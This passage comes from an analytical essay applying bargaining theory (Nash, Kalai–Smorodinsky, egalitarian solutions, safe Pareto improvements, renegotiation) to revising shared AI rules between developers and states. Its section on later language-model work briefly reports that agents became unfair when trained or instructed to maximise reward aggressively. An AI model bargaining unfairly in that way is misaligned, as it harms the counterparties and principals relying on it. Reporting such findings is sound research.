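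The loss could matter before negotiations begin. If B expects the Nash solution, it is better off if nobody builds a monitoring tool that would enlarge the options in this way. B might therefore refuse to fund the research or to allow tests of the tool in its data centres.

### What each solution gives up

The Nash solution violates a requirement called monotonicity. In the full version, due to Ehud Kalai, no party may end up worse off when more options become available and the default stays the same. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of axioms from Nash's and showed that only one solution satisfies them. Their weaker version of monotonicity protects B only if A's best possible payoff is unchanged and B can get at least as much as before at every level of A's payoff.

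If an option that pays A 2 and B nothing is added to the original shape, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (1.09, 0.55), while the egalitarian solution stays where it was. B loses 0.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because A's highest possible payoff has risen.

| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one loses when options grow | No | Only under the weaker condition | Yes |
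| Removing options that the parties did not choose changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| The units of each party's payoff don't matter | Yes | Yes | No |

The tariff talks illustrate the second and third rows. Suppose the EU's payoff is 2(1 − *t*) and the candidate's is *t*. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give a tariff of 1/2. If a court then rules out every tariff below 1/2, the Nash solution is still 1/2. But the EU's best possible payoff has fallen from 2 to 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff rises to 2/3. Kıbrıs notes that theorists disagree about whether the lost options are irrelevant. Negotiators who used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have a reason to argue about each side's best possible payoff.

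The egalitarian solution depends on the units used to measure payoffs. With the payoffs 2(1 − *t*) and *t*, equal gains require a tariff of 2/3. Measuring the EU's payoff as 1 − *t* instead leaves its preferences unchanged but lowers the egalitarian tariff to 1/2. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a basic division in the field. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat payoffs as numbers that only represent a party's preferences, while the egalitarian solution gives them a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Two companies could perhaps compare their lost revenue in dollars, but judging whether the United States and China gain equally in security is much harder.

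Requiring equal gains can also leave possible gains unused. If an agreement could give A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 1, the egalitarian solution in its simplest form gives each party only 1. The parties can fix this by letting A take the remaining 1.

No bargaining solution has all the advantages. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch considers solutions that treat identical parties alike, never pass over an agreement that everyone would prefer, and don't depend on units. Among these, only Nash's choice is always unchanged when unchosen options are removed, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is monotonic. With three or more parties, such as the six companies in the White House Accord, even the weaker kind of monotonicity can conflict with the first two requirements.

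### Agreements reached in stages

B's loss in the expansion example depends on the default of (0, 0). If A and B had already agreed on (0.75, 0.75), and that agreement stayed in force until they replaced it, B could refuse (1, 0.7). The table compares a single negotiation over the larger shape with a two-step negotiation in which A and B first settle on (0.75, 0.75) and then bargain from there.

| | One negotiation over all the options | First (0.75, 0.75), then a revision |
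|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 1.00, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.76 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.76 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.77 |

Under the Nash solution, a developer in A's position that expects new options should refuse to sign yet, while B should want to sign as soon as possible. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, their interests are reversed, though the difference is small. The egalitarian solution is the only one under which it doesn't matter whether they sign before or after the new options appear.

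Kalai (1977) required that the parties reach the same agreement whether they solve a problem directly or first solve a smaller one and use its solution as the default for the larger one. He showed that this requirement helps to single out the proportional solutions, which always divide gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the one with a ratio of 1 to 1. The requirement is demanding because, as *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) points out, it must hold for whatever smaller problem the parties solve first.

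Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, studies a situation much like that of AI developers today. The parties know their present options but not whether more will appear. They could wait, but if talks broke down they would get only the default. An interim agreement would protect them, but a party might refuse to sign if it feared weakening its position later. He proves that, under three mild conditions, only the proportional solutions always allow an interim agreement that improves the default for everyone without affecting the final outcome.

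In the example, an interim agreement worth 0.5 to each party would not change the egalitarian outcome, which would still be 0.75 or 0.77, depending on which shape is real. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the same agreement would lower B's final payoff in the larger shape from 0.77 to 0.745, so B might not sign it. The parties could instead write two contracts in advance, one for each shape. Rachmilevitch replies that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they give no protection if talks fail before anyone knows which contract applies.

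Frequent revision may also make the choice of principle less important. O'Neill and colleagues model options that grow continuously, with each agreement serving as the default for the next. As the steps get smaller, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same path. The second column of the table suggests why. The part of the frontier still in dispute is a short straight line, and on a straight line both solutions pick the midpoint. Regular small revisions could bring some of this benefit to AI rules, but a sudden breakthrough in verification would still leave the parties with one large, contested step.

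### Normative disagreement between AI agents

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) used software agents to study what happens when two sides follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone. They call this difference normative disagreement. They imagined two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and don't coordinate before deploying them.

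Their simplest test is a repeated game with the same gains as the choice between the computing limit and the tests. Two players each pick one of two actions. If both pick the first, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both pick the second, each gets 2. If they pick different actions, neither gets anything. Neither player can gain by cheating, so any failure comes from disagreement over which outcome to aim for.

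Some principles would be hard to defend in any game. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle would favour the second. If it were between (3, 2) and (2, 3), all impartial principles would recommend a fair coin toss. Disagreement is a problem in games like the one with (4, 1) and (2, 2), where the parties' positions are asymmetric and reasonable people could defend either outcome.

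Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two existing methods for producing cooperation. In one, a variant of tit-for-tat, agents cooperate according to a principle the designer chooses and punish departures from it. In the other, the designer specifies no principle, and each agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs.

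In games with only one sensible way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same principle and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. Nobody designed the second training method to produce disagreement, but some pairs learned to aim for (4, 1) and others for (2, 2), so cooperation often failed when the researchers mixed the pairs.

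In the paper, ordinary tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook an honest disagreement for cheating and punished it. The remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow more than one principle. An agent with this policy starts with one principle from a list, and picks again from the list if its partner seems to be following another reasonable principle. It punishes only when no such principle explains what the partner is doing.

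The researchers tested this in a game in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. One principle is to maximise the total payoff, which the players do by always collecting a joint coin together, although one of them benefits more from it. The other principle also gives weight to equality, so it lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. In the table, 0 means a complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two principles.

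| First player follows | Second player: total payoff | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Its score rose to 0.69 when only the second player became flexible and to 0.91 when only the first did, so one flexible party may be enough. When the players swapped principles, they scored 0.92, probably because a player that cares only about the total doesn't object to getting the smaller share. But with the principles swapped, making the first player flexible lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.85.

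The agents were small networks playing simple games, and each knew exactly what the other would gain from every outcome. The programmers also supplied the list of principles. Real negotiators have reasons to hide their payoffs, and they can easily present a self-serving demand as a principle. The experiment is good evidence that training agents to cooperate doesn't by itself determine which cooperative outcome they will reach, but weaker evidence that flexible agents would do as well outside the laboratory.

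### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent can be exploited. As Stastny and colleagues point out, if one agent accepts either principle and the other accepts only equality, they end up with equality. Applied to A and B, with payoffs again measured as gains over the old rule, the choice between insisting and being flexible looks like this. (If both are flexible, they toss a coin.)

| | B insists on the tests | B accepts either |
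|---|---|---|
| **A insists on the computing limit** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If A thinks B will insist, A should be flexible and get 2 rather than nothing. If A is confident that B will be flexible, it should insist and get 4. With these numbers, each developer does better by insisting when it believes the other is more than 2/3 likely to be flexible. So a reputation for flexibility helps avoid breakdowns but also gives the other side a reason to insist.

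Stastny and colleagues prove a general limit on how well agents can do if they refuse to be exploited. If B insists on the tests in a way that can't be exploited, A can't get more than 2 by resisting. Similarly, if A insists on the computing limit in a way that can't be exploited, B can't get more than 1 by resisting. So when the two meet, A gets at most 2 and B at most 1. Compared with either agreement, this is worse for one of them and no better for the other. To do better than this against those with other principles, agents must leave themselves open to some exploitation.

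### Later work with language models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with agents built on language models. The nearest test is in *Normative Modules*, by Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024). They gave such agents a component that learns from interactions with peers which of several institutions the group treats as authoritative. These agents cooperated more stably than agents without the component. But they were learning which norm a group already followed, which is easier than resolving a dispute between two parties with different norms.

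In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), models from different companies negotiate with each other in games where the parties' interests conflict and games where they partly coincide. The paper sorts the games by what is at stake, so its results don't isolate the effect of clashing principles.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises research in which a language model's fairness emerged from its initial training but was not guaranteed to last. Unfair behaviour was associated with instructions to maximise reward aggressively, and third-party enforcement only partly corrected it. In an earlier bargaining game, further training for reward destroyed the balance between the two sides, although another team nearly restored it by changing the order of the training tasks. If these findings hold for current models, two developers could unintentionally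 give their agents different principles of fairness just by training or instructing them differently.

The paper concludes that designers should enforce fairness while a system is running rather than rely on training. Enforcement could hold an agent to a principle, but the designers would still have to agree on which one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents might make commitments to each other based on values. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to be principled, which is another way to exploit other agents.

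### Agreeing on a principle in advance

Developers and states could agree on a principle for choosing between rules before anyone knows what the options will be. Once the options are known, each side can work out which principle benefits it. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation with a partner that was 2,000 times his side's size and could buy ingredients much more cheaply. The partner's lower prices could save $5 million, and the two sides had to decide how to divide the savings. He observes that when two views of a problem lead to different answers, each side picks the one that favours it, and that even a single set of axioms can give different answers if the parties frame the problem differently.

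Advance agreement works best when the parties don't know whom the new options will favour. Suppose the shape in the expansion example is equally likely to grow in A's favour, to include (1, 0.7), or in B's favour, to include (0.7, 1). Each party would then get 0.85 on average under the Nash solution, but only 0.77 under either of the other two solutions. Both would therefore choose the Nash solution in advance, even though it is the one that can leave a party with less than before. B would still prefer the Nash solution as long as it thought the chance of an expansion in A's favour was below about 77 percent.

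This weakens the case for the egalitarian solution, but it also shows a problem with advance agreements. If the options grow in A's favour, B is supposed to accept 0.7. But if an earlier agreement worth 0.75 to B is still in force and B can veto the change, B probably will. A can foresee this, so A has little reason to rely on B's promise unless it is binding or B expects to need A's goodwill later. Compensation would help if the parties could transfer payoffs one for one. They could choose (1, 0.7), and A could transfer 0.15 to B, leaving each with 0.85 whichever way the options grew. Rival companies might do this with money or access to computing power, but rival governments would find it harder, particularly if the loss concerned their security.

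The parties also already know a lot about their positions. A common limit would hold back a leader in AI most, so that leader will prefer principles that take this into account. Krasner's history suggests that a principle adopted under one balance of power may not survive a change in that balance. An agreement between the United States and China to share gains equally might last only until one of them thought it could do better by leaving.

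Even a sincere agreement on equal gains would be hard to apply, since each party could exaggerate how much a new rule would hurt it. A principle based on things outsiders can measure would be easier to check. Chen and Maskin note that some natural solutions, such as a fifty-fifty split of a single good, depend on more than the parties' payoffs. The AI equivalent might be an equal percentage cut in the computing power used for training. Such a cut wouldn't hurt everyone equally, but the parties could agree on whether it had happened.

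For most shared AI rules, a minimum guarantee seems more realistic than a complete principle for dividing the gains. The parties could promise in advance that no revision will leave any of them worse off than the rule in force. They could also look for a safe Pareto improvement, which is a commitment that leaves everyone at least as well off however the original game would have been played. Or they could let a majority decide, though it may divide the gains at the minority's expense. In the expansion example, a guarantee of 0.75 each would rule out (1, 0.7) unless A compensated B. It would also narrow the dispute, because A's payoff would have to lie between 0.75 and 0.83 and B's between 0.75 and 0.775, so even the party that lost the argument would have no reason to prefer the old rule.

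## What does it prove that a new rule would leave everyone better off?

A guarantee that no revision will leave a party worse off is useful only if the parties can tell which revisions meet it. People who propose a new rule often claim that it would leave everyone better off, and conclude that the parties should adopt it. This argument has five premises:

1. The parties know what would happen under the default.
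2. The comparison includes everyone the change affects.
3. It measures their gains correctly.
4. Each party cares about its own gain, not about how much its rivals gain.
5. The change does not weaken any party in later bargaining.

Suppose A and B are considering an audit rule, under which no developer may release a powerful model until an accredited auditor has tested it. Each expects a payoff of 4 under the old rule and 6 under the audit rule. If all five premises are true, neither has a selfish reason to refuse, but each premise can easily be false.

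### When nobody knows the default

Even if the old rule would continue, the parties can disagree about what will happen under it. A company that expects Congress to pass a strict law soon may see voluntary audits as a gain, because they could make the law milder, while a company that expects Congress to do nothing may see them as only a burden.

The parties may also disagree about each other. Suppose A and B each want to be first to release a powerful new AI agent, and releasing both at once would be dangerous. Each can either insist on going first or wait.

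| | B insists | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use these payoffs in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* and point out that each player may expect to win. A and B would then each expect 5, and no agreement could give both what they expect, because their payoffs never add up to more than 6. A developer that privately expects less also has a reason to claim that it expects 5.

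Sometimes it is clear what would happen without the new rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers would carry on under the old rule, so an agreement to slow down clearly benefits both. But in games with several equilibria, there may be no good way to predict the outcome. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls equilibrium selection "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

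### Who is left out

A smaller developer, C, might get 2 under the old rule and 1.5 under the audit rule, because an audit costs it almost as much as it costs A. The audit rule is then not a Pareto improvement, even though A and B both gain. Some of their gain might come from customers C lost.

The consent of A and B is also little evidence that the public would benefit. When two companies fix prices, both benefit, but their customers pay more. Audits would probably make models safer, but they could also delay them and make them more expensive. People whom an unsafe model would have harmed benefit from the audits, while a patient waiting for a drug that the model could help discover may be worse off.

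A defender of the audit rule can reply that the old rule also exposes people to risks they never accepted, so keeping it isn't neutral. Almost any change also hurts at least one person among millions, so hardly any rule could change if nobody were allowed to lose. It is therefore easiest to show that everyone gains when only a few parties are counted, which is also when showing it proves the least.

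### Winners who could compensate the losers

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which hurt landlords but made grain cheaper for everyone else.

The audit rule passes this test if payoffs are transferable, because A and B gain 4 between them and C loses only 0.5. If A and B each pay C 0.3, the three get 5.7, 5.7 and 2.1, and the change is a Pareto improvement for them. Without these payments, C is worse off. Kaldor thought that whether to pay the compensation was a political question, which economists could not answer as economists.

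Hicks later defended the test by arguing that people who lose from one change will probably gain from others, so almost everyone benefits in the long run. This is more plausible for citizens who live under thousands of rules than for a small developer, which could go out of business after the first change that hurts it.

A change and its later reversal can also both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941, because the change can affect how much compensation the winners could provide. If people measure gains by willingness to pay, a rich company's convenience may count for more than a poor person's safety.

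Actual compensation is the better standard for AI rules where it is practical. For example, large developers could subsidise audits for small ones. But nobody can compensate the people who die in a disaster, so a rule that shifts serious risk onto the public needs a different justification.

### Measuring the gains

Much of the benefit of a safety rule is a lower chance of disaster, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a developer gets 10 under the old rule and 9 under the audit rule, unless a disaster leaves it with nothing. If audits reduce the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 percent, the developer's expected payoff rises from 8 to 8.55. If the chance under the old rule was 10 percent, the expected payoff falls from 9 to 8.55. The developer gains from the audit rule only if the original risk was above 14.5 percent, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether it was.

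Even if the higher estimate is right, a disaster probably wouldn't have happened under the old rule either. In that case, the developer ends up with 9 instead of 10 and may feel that it gave up 1 for nothing. So a rule that everyone expects to gain from can still leave them worse off.

Outsiders can reasonably accept a developer's judgement that it gains from a rule when the stakes are the cost of an audit or the loss of a customer, because the developer knows its own interests best. They have less reason to accept it when the gain depends on the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. It is also hard to say whether a government gains, since ministers, generals and voters may rank the same rule differently.

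### Relative gains

In the earlier bargaining example, a limit on computing power raised A's payoff from 4 to 8 and B's from 4 to 5. B gains, but falls well behind A. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* in 1988 that states often reject such agreements, because a partner that gains more today could be a more dangerous enemy tomorrow. He represented a state's view of an agreement as

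U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much it worries about the gap between them. He expected k to be larger between rivals than between allies.

Under the old rule, A and B have equal payoffs, so B's U is 4. Under the computing limit, B's U is 5 − 3k, which is less than 4 if k is above 1/3. B would then refuse the limit even though it raises B's own payoff. B would still accept a rule that gave each of them 6, however large k was.

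Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains are a serious obstacle mainly when there are only two states, and that the problem shrinks quickly as more join. Grieco's formula illustrates this if B compares itself with the average of five rivals. Suppose A gets 8 and the other four stay at 4, for an average of 4.8. An offer of 5 would move B slightly above that average, so B accepts whatever the value of k.

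Snidal's reply is more reassuring about the six companies in the White House Accord than about the United States and China. Those two governments are fairly close to the two-state case in advanced AI, and each sees the other as its main competitor.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, explained the concern without assuming that states care about gaps for their own sake. In his model, each state wants only to do as well as possible itself, but a state that gains more may be able to use that advantage to attack the other later. Cooperation breaks down when force is worth using despite the losses from fighting, and becomes possible again when those losses are too great. Whether the concern applies to AI therefore depends mainly on whether a lead in the technology can be used to coerce other states, for instance through cyberattacks. If it can, a government may sensibly refuse a rule that would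 make its country richer and safer in the short run.

### Weaker in the next negotiation

Companies face a version of Powell's problem without any threat of war. Suppose the computing limit gives B 5 this year instead of 4, but A uses its larger gain to build such a lead that B has to accept 2 next year. B gets 7 over the two years, compared with 8 under the old rule.

A could promise not to exploit its lead, but it will be tempted to break the promise once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that this temptation can explain some wars. A declining state may prefer to fight now if it expects a rising state to rewrite any bargain later.

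A can solve the problem by compensating B in advance. If A gives B 1.5 in the first year, B gets 8.5 in total and gains from the agreement. This doesn't work if the later loss is too large. If B expected to lose 4 a year for the next ten years, A could not make up for it this year even by giving away its whole payoff of 8.

The limit could also lapse after a year unless both parties renewed it. But if A had pulled ahead by then, the old rule would no longer give B what it used to. The audit rule carries a smaller risk of this kind, since A might learn from an auditor's report how far behind B is and use that to demand better terms.

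### An unjust starting point

Even if all five premises are true, the default may be unfair. Suppose A got ahead by skipping safety tests that B carried out, so that under the old rule A gets 10 and B gets 1. A revision that gives them 11 and 1.5 is a Pareto improvement, but one that gives them 8 and 5 is not, because A loses. Accepting only Pareto improvements therefore protects A's unfair lead. More generally, Amartya Sen wrote in 1970 that a society can be Pareto optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting".

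The public is in a similar position if the old rule lets developers expose people to serious danger. Paying the developers to stop could be a Pareto improvement, but forbidding the dangerous conduct without paying them would not be, because the developers would lose.

The natural reply is that B is still better off with 1.5 than with 1, and that rejecting the revision would not correct the injustice. One can accept the gain and still object to stopping there. This reply works if the old rule is the only alternative. It is weaker if B could have held out for 5, or if A will later treat the smaller revision as a final settlement. The five premises compare the new rule only with the default, so they can't show that it is better than other possible rules.

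### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement deals with one of these problems, not knowing what would happen without the new rule, because it leaves no party worse off however they would have played the original game.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Without armies, the payoffs would be the same, except that two competing demands would give each country 1 instead of leading to war. But both countries raise armies, because a country without one could be invaded.

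The two parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can jointly instruct the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat competing demands as if they were worth −3. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. Where the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing changes in any other case.

Formally, let Π(G) be the outcome when the commissions play the original game G, and Π(G′) the outcome when they play the modified game G′. Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

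u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for each country with certainty, where u is the country's true payoff and not the one in the instructions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an action doesn't affect their other choices. They also assume that the commissions play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the actions and rescaling each party's payoffs turns one game into the other.

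The hard part is convincing a rival that your commission will treat a harmless outcome as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this requires more transparency than seems attainable when people make the decisions in their minds. They propose commitments that others can check afterwards from what the parties did.

One such commitment uses a token game, in which the parties write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. These choices have no effect by themselves, but the parties have already committed to a real action for each possible combination.

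### A token game with payments

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add an option to Chicken. In the example of the two AI releases, B can cancel its release, which gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. B would never do this unprompted, since it gets at least 1 by waiting. But cancelling produces a total of 8 instead of 6, and A can share the extra with B.

A and B therefore agree to play a token game first and then act on the result.

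| Written choices | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) | What the developers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both really insist and a 7/12 chance that both wait |
| A insists, B waits | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B cancels and A pays it 3 |
| A waits, B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B cancels and A pays it 5 |
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B cancels and A pays it 4 |

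Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. A payoff of 5 stays the same and every lower payoff rises, so neither developer loses in any row. The developers don't have to agree on which row they would have ended up in.

The rescaling also preserves the developers' incentives. In both games, a developer does better by insisting if it thinks the other has less than a 1/6 chance of insisting, and better by waiting if it thinks the chance is higher.

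The new rule keeps a 5/12 chance of disaster when both developers insist, because removing it could leave one of them worse off. Suppose B cancelled in that case too, and A paid it 4. Each developer would then always get more by insisting than by waiting, so both would insist and get 4 each. That is much better than a clash, but a developer that would have won 5 in the original game loses 1. The change is therefore no longer safe, and a developer that expects to win has a reason to refuse it.

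The other objections still apply in the token game. When A insists and B waits, A still gets 5, but its lead over B falls from 4 to 2. If A cares at all about relative gains, it is worse off. The table also leaves out any customers who wanted B's product.

If B can't cancel, no outcome is worth more than 6 in total, and payments between the two developers can't produce a safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside investor. A and B sell the investor a security that pays 24 if both write "insist" and nothing otherwise. If both write it, they avoid the real clash and share a payoff of 6, but paying the investor 24 leaves each with −9, as before. An investor who thinks each will insist with probability 1/6 expects a payout one time in 36, so the security is worth 2/3. A and B can split this price and gain 1/3 each, whatever happens.

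This version is attractive for safety because the dangerous double release never happens. But the investor profits when both developers insist, so the scheme depends on keeping the investor from influencing them. A and B also mustn't learn the price before they choose, since it could change what they believe about each other.

### How often the methods work

To see how common safe Pareto improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and checked which methods could produce one.

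| Method | Games with an improvement | Games in which both players could gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 8% | 8% |
| One fixed agreement with payments | 10% | 10% |
| Altered goals for representatives | 6% | 6% |
| Altered goals with payments | 12% | 12% |
| Token game | 9% | 8% |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 11% | 8% |
| Token game with payments | 46% | 13% |

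Payments make token games far more useful, but mostly for only one player in any given game. In 33 percent of all games, payments made an improvement possible for just one of the two players. The other would lose nothing by agreeing but would have no reason to make an effort.

In 8 percent of the games, a token game with payments could benefit both players, but they preferred different versions of it. They would then have to bargain over which version to use, like parties choosing among several better rules. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments generally make this bargaining harder by giving the players more ways to divide the gains.

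The 46 percent figure is based on random payoffs and assumes unlimited payments with no losses in transfer, so it doesn't estimate the chance of finding a safe Pareto improvement in a real dispute over AI. The comparison between methods is more informative. It suggests that developers who can pay each other have many more options than governments arguing over security.

### What the guarantee depends on

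The commitments have to be binding even when both developers want to change them. If A writes "wait" and B writes "insist", A must hand over 5 of its 8, and a court could enforce that payment under an ordinary contract. Enforcement is harder if both insist, because both developers then want to abandon the agreement. Instead of drawing lots, they could let B cancel and split the 8. If they expect to do this, both will insist from the start, and the guarantee fails.

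They also need to know the payoffs. If cancelling actually leaves B with −3 instead of 0, a payment of 3 brings B only to 0, less than the 1 it would have had by waiting in the original game. B could warn A, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate its loss. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as an obstacle to a related method, in which a party adopts an additional goal in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of what it really cares about.

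The most debatable assumption is that people play games with the same structure in the same way. Schelling's focal points show that labels and context can matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any relevant context belongs in the description of the game, and that two games with different contexts may not count as the same. This reply preserves the assumption but makes it apply less often. They also note a problem with using Chicken as an example, which is that a player may win admiration for accepting a grave risk. So a developer that wants to look bold to investors might get little credit for writing "insist" on a piece of paper.

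People may also be less careful when they lose 2 in a clash instead of 9. If both would have waited in the original game but insist in the token game, each gets −2 instead of 3.

Finally, each party has to want to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, warns that a party may demand more if it expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften the consequences. One remedy is for each party to demand only what it would have demanded if the other had not taken part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that look for a better outcome when their original choices would have led to an inefficient one. This approach relies on each side being able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances. That may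 be possible with software, but a company can't check what a rival's board would have decided in other circumstances.

The Center also discusses a gap in the justification for these methods, which is that a safe Pareto improvement may be better than the default but not better than every other plan. If neither A nor B was sure of winning, they might do better still by agreeing to split the 8 equally.

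### What developers and states could do now

Two developers could use a token game today for a limited commercial dispute, such as whose format for incident reports should become the standard. They could put the money in escrow, use a public source of random numbers for any lottery, and pay the loser's cost of switching. A court could later check whether they had kept the contract.

The agreement in the Chicken example would be much riskier under antitrust law, because paying a competitor to cancel a release restricts output. The developers could not defend it by showing that they both gained, since the law exists partly to protect the customers they left out.

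Developers can't yet rely on altered goals either. They could show each other the instructions they give to an AI negotiator, but that wouldn't prove the model will follow them when the stakes are high. Human negotiators are even harder to inspect.

States can sign treaties that include payments and conditional duties. They can also promise not to take certain visible actions, another kind of commitment that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study. But giving up an action is a safe Pareto improvement only if the remaining game is at least as good for every party, however they play it. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions doesn't automatically meet that condition, and a rival may find it hard to check whether the promise is being kept.

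A token game over national security is much less realistic. No court could force a government to cancel a strategic AI programme because of what its negotiator wrote, and few governments would accept a lottery with a real chance of disaster. The White House Accord also has no legal enforcer. Its members could still compensate a company that lost from a revision, but they would first have to agree on what that company would have received without the revision.

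## Does readiness to revise a rule weaken it?

The token game for Chicken fails if both developers expect to cancel the lottery whenever they both insist. Any rule that the parties enforce themselves can fail in the same way. If they always accept a change that benefits them both, they will also agree to call off a punishment that hurts them both. A party that foresees this has less reason to fear the punishment.

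Readiness to revise a rule may also discourage developers from investing in safety, because a developer that has spent money on better safeguards can comply more cheaply, and the others may therefore ask more of it at the next negotiation.

### A punishment that both sides want to cancel

Suppose A and B have agreed to test their models before release. In each period, say a quarter, they get these payoffs:

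| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A breaches** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that the developers repeat every quarter with no fixed end. The discount factor δ is what a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth to a developer now. δ is low if the developer is impatient or doubts that the rule will still matter by then.

The simplest threat is that a single breach ends cooperation for good. If A always complies, it gets 4 a quarter, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it gets 6 once and 1 a quarter from then on. The threat deters A if

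4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 6 − 5δ, so δ must be at least 2/5.

But once A has cheated, carrying out the threat gives each developer a payoff of 1 per quarter when each could have 4. B might well propose to overlook the breach, and A would accept. If A expects this, cheating gives it 6 in one quarter and 4 in every quarter after that, which is better than complying, however patient A is.

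Waiting briefly before resuming cooperation helps deter cheating, but not as much as a permanent breakdown. If both developers breach for one quarter and then resume cooperation, A gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the next quarter, so δ must be at least 2/3. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, finds a similar effect in a model of climate agreements. If countries renegotiate soon after a breach, they may have to settle for smaller emission cuts, because large ones would make cheating too tempting.

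Farrell and Maskin argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) that players who believe they can cooperate won't give up on it just because one of them once cheated. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a plan that is worse for both players than the plan it prescribes after some other history. The threat of permanent breach fails this test because both developers would rather go back to complying. Bernheim and Ray developed the idea independently in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989).

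### Making the cheater do penance

A and B could agree on a different punishment, in which the cheater complies for one quarter while the other developer does not. After that, both comply again. If A cheats, it gets 6 and then 0, instead of 4 and 4. The penance deters it if

4 + 4δ ≥ 6

so δ must be at least 1/2.

B gets 6 during A's penance and would get only 4 by forgiving A, so B does not want to cancel the punishment. A would like to cancel it but needs B's consent.

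A must also be willing to do the penance. If A breaches again instead, it has to start its penance the next quarter, so it gets 1 and then 0. Doing the penance now gives it 0 and then 4. A therefore accepts the penance if 4δ ≥ 1, which is true whenever δ is at least 1/2.

The one-quarter penance requires slightly more patience than the threat of permanent breach, but the developers can remove this difference by tossing a coin after each quarter of penance to decide whether it continues. The required discount factor then falls to 2/5, because at that value the penance is exactly as bad for A as permanent breach. In this game, A and B can therefore remain open to every mutual improvement without losing any deterrence.

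Imperfect monitoring makes penance less effective. If B catches only 80 percent of breaches, the one-quarter version needs a δ of at least 5/8. If B catches only half, the penance can't deter a developer that discounts the future at all.

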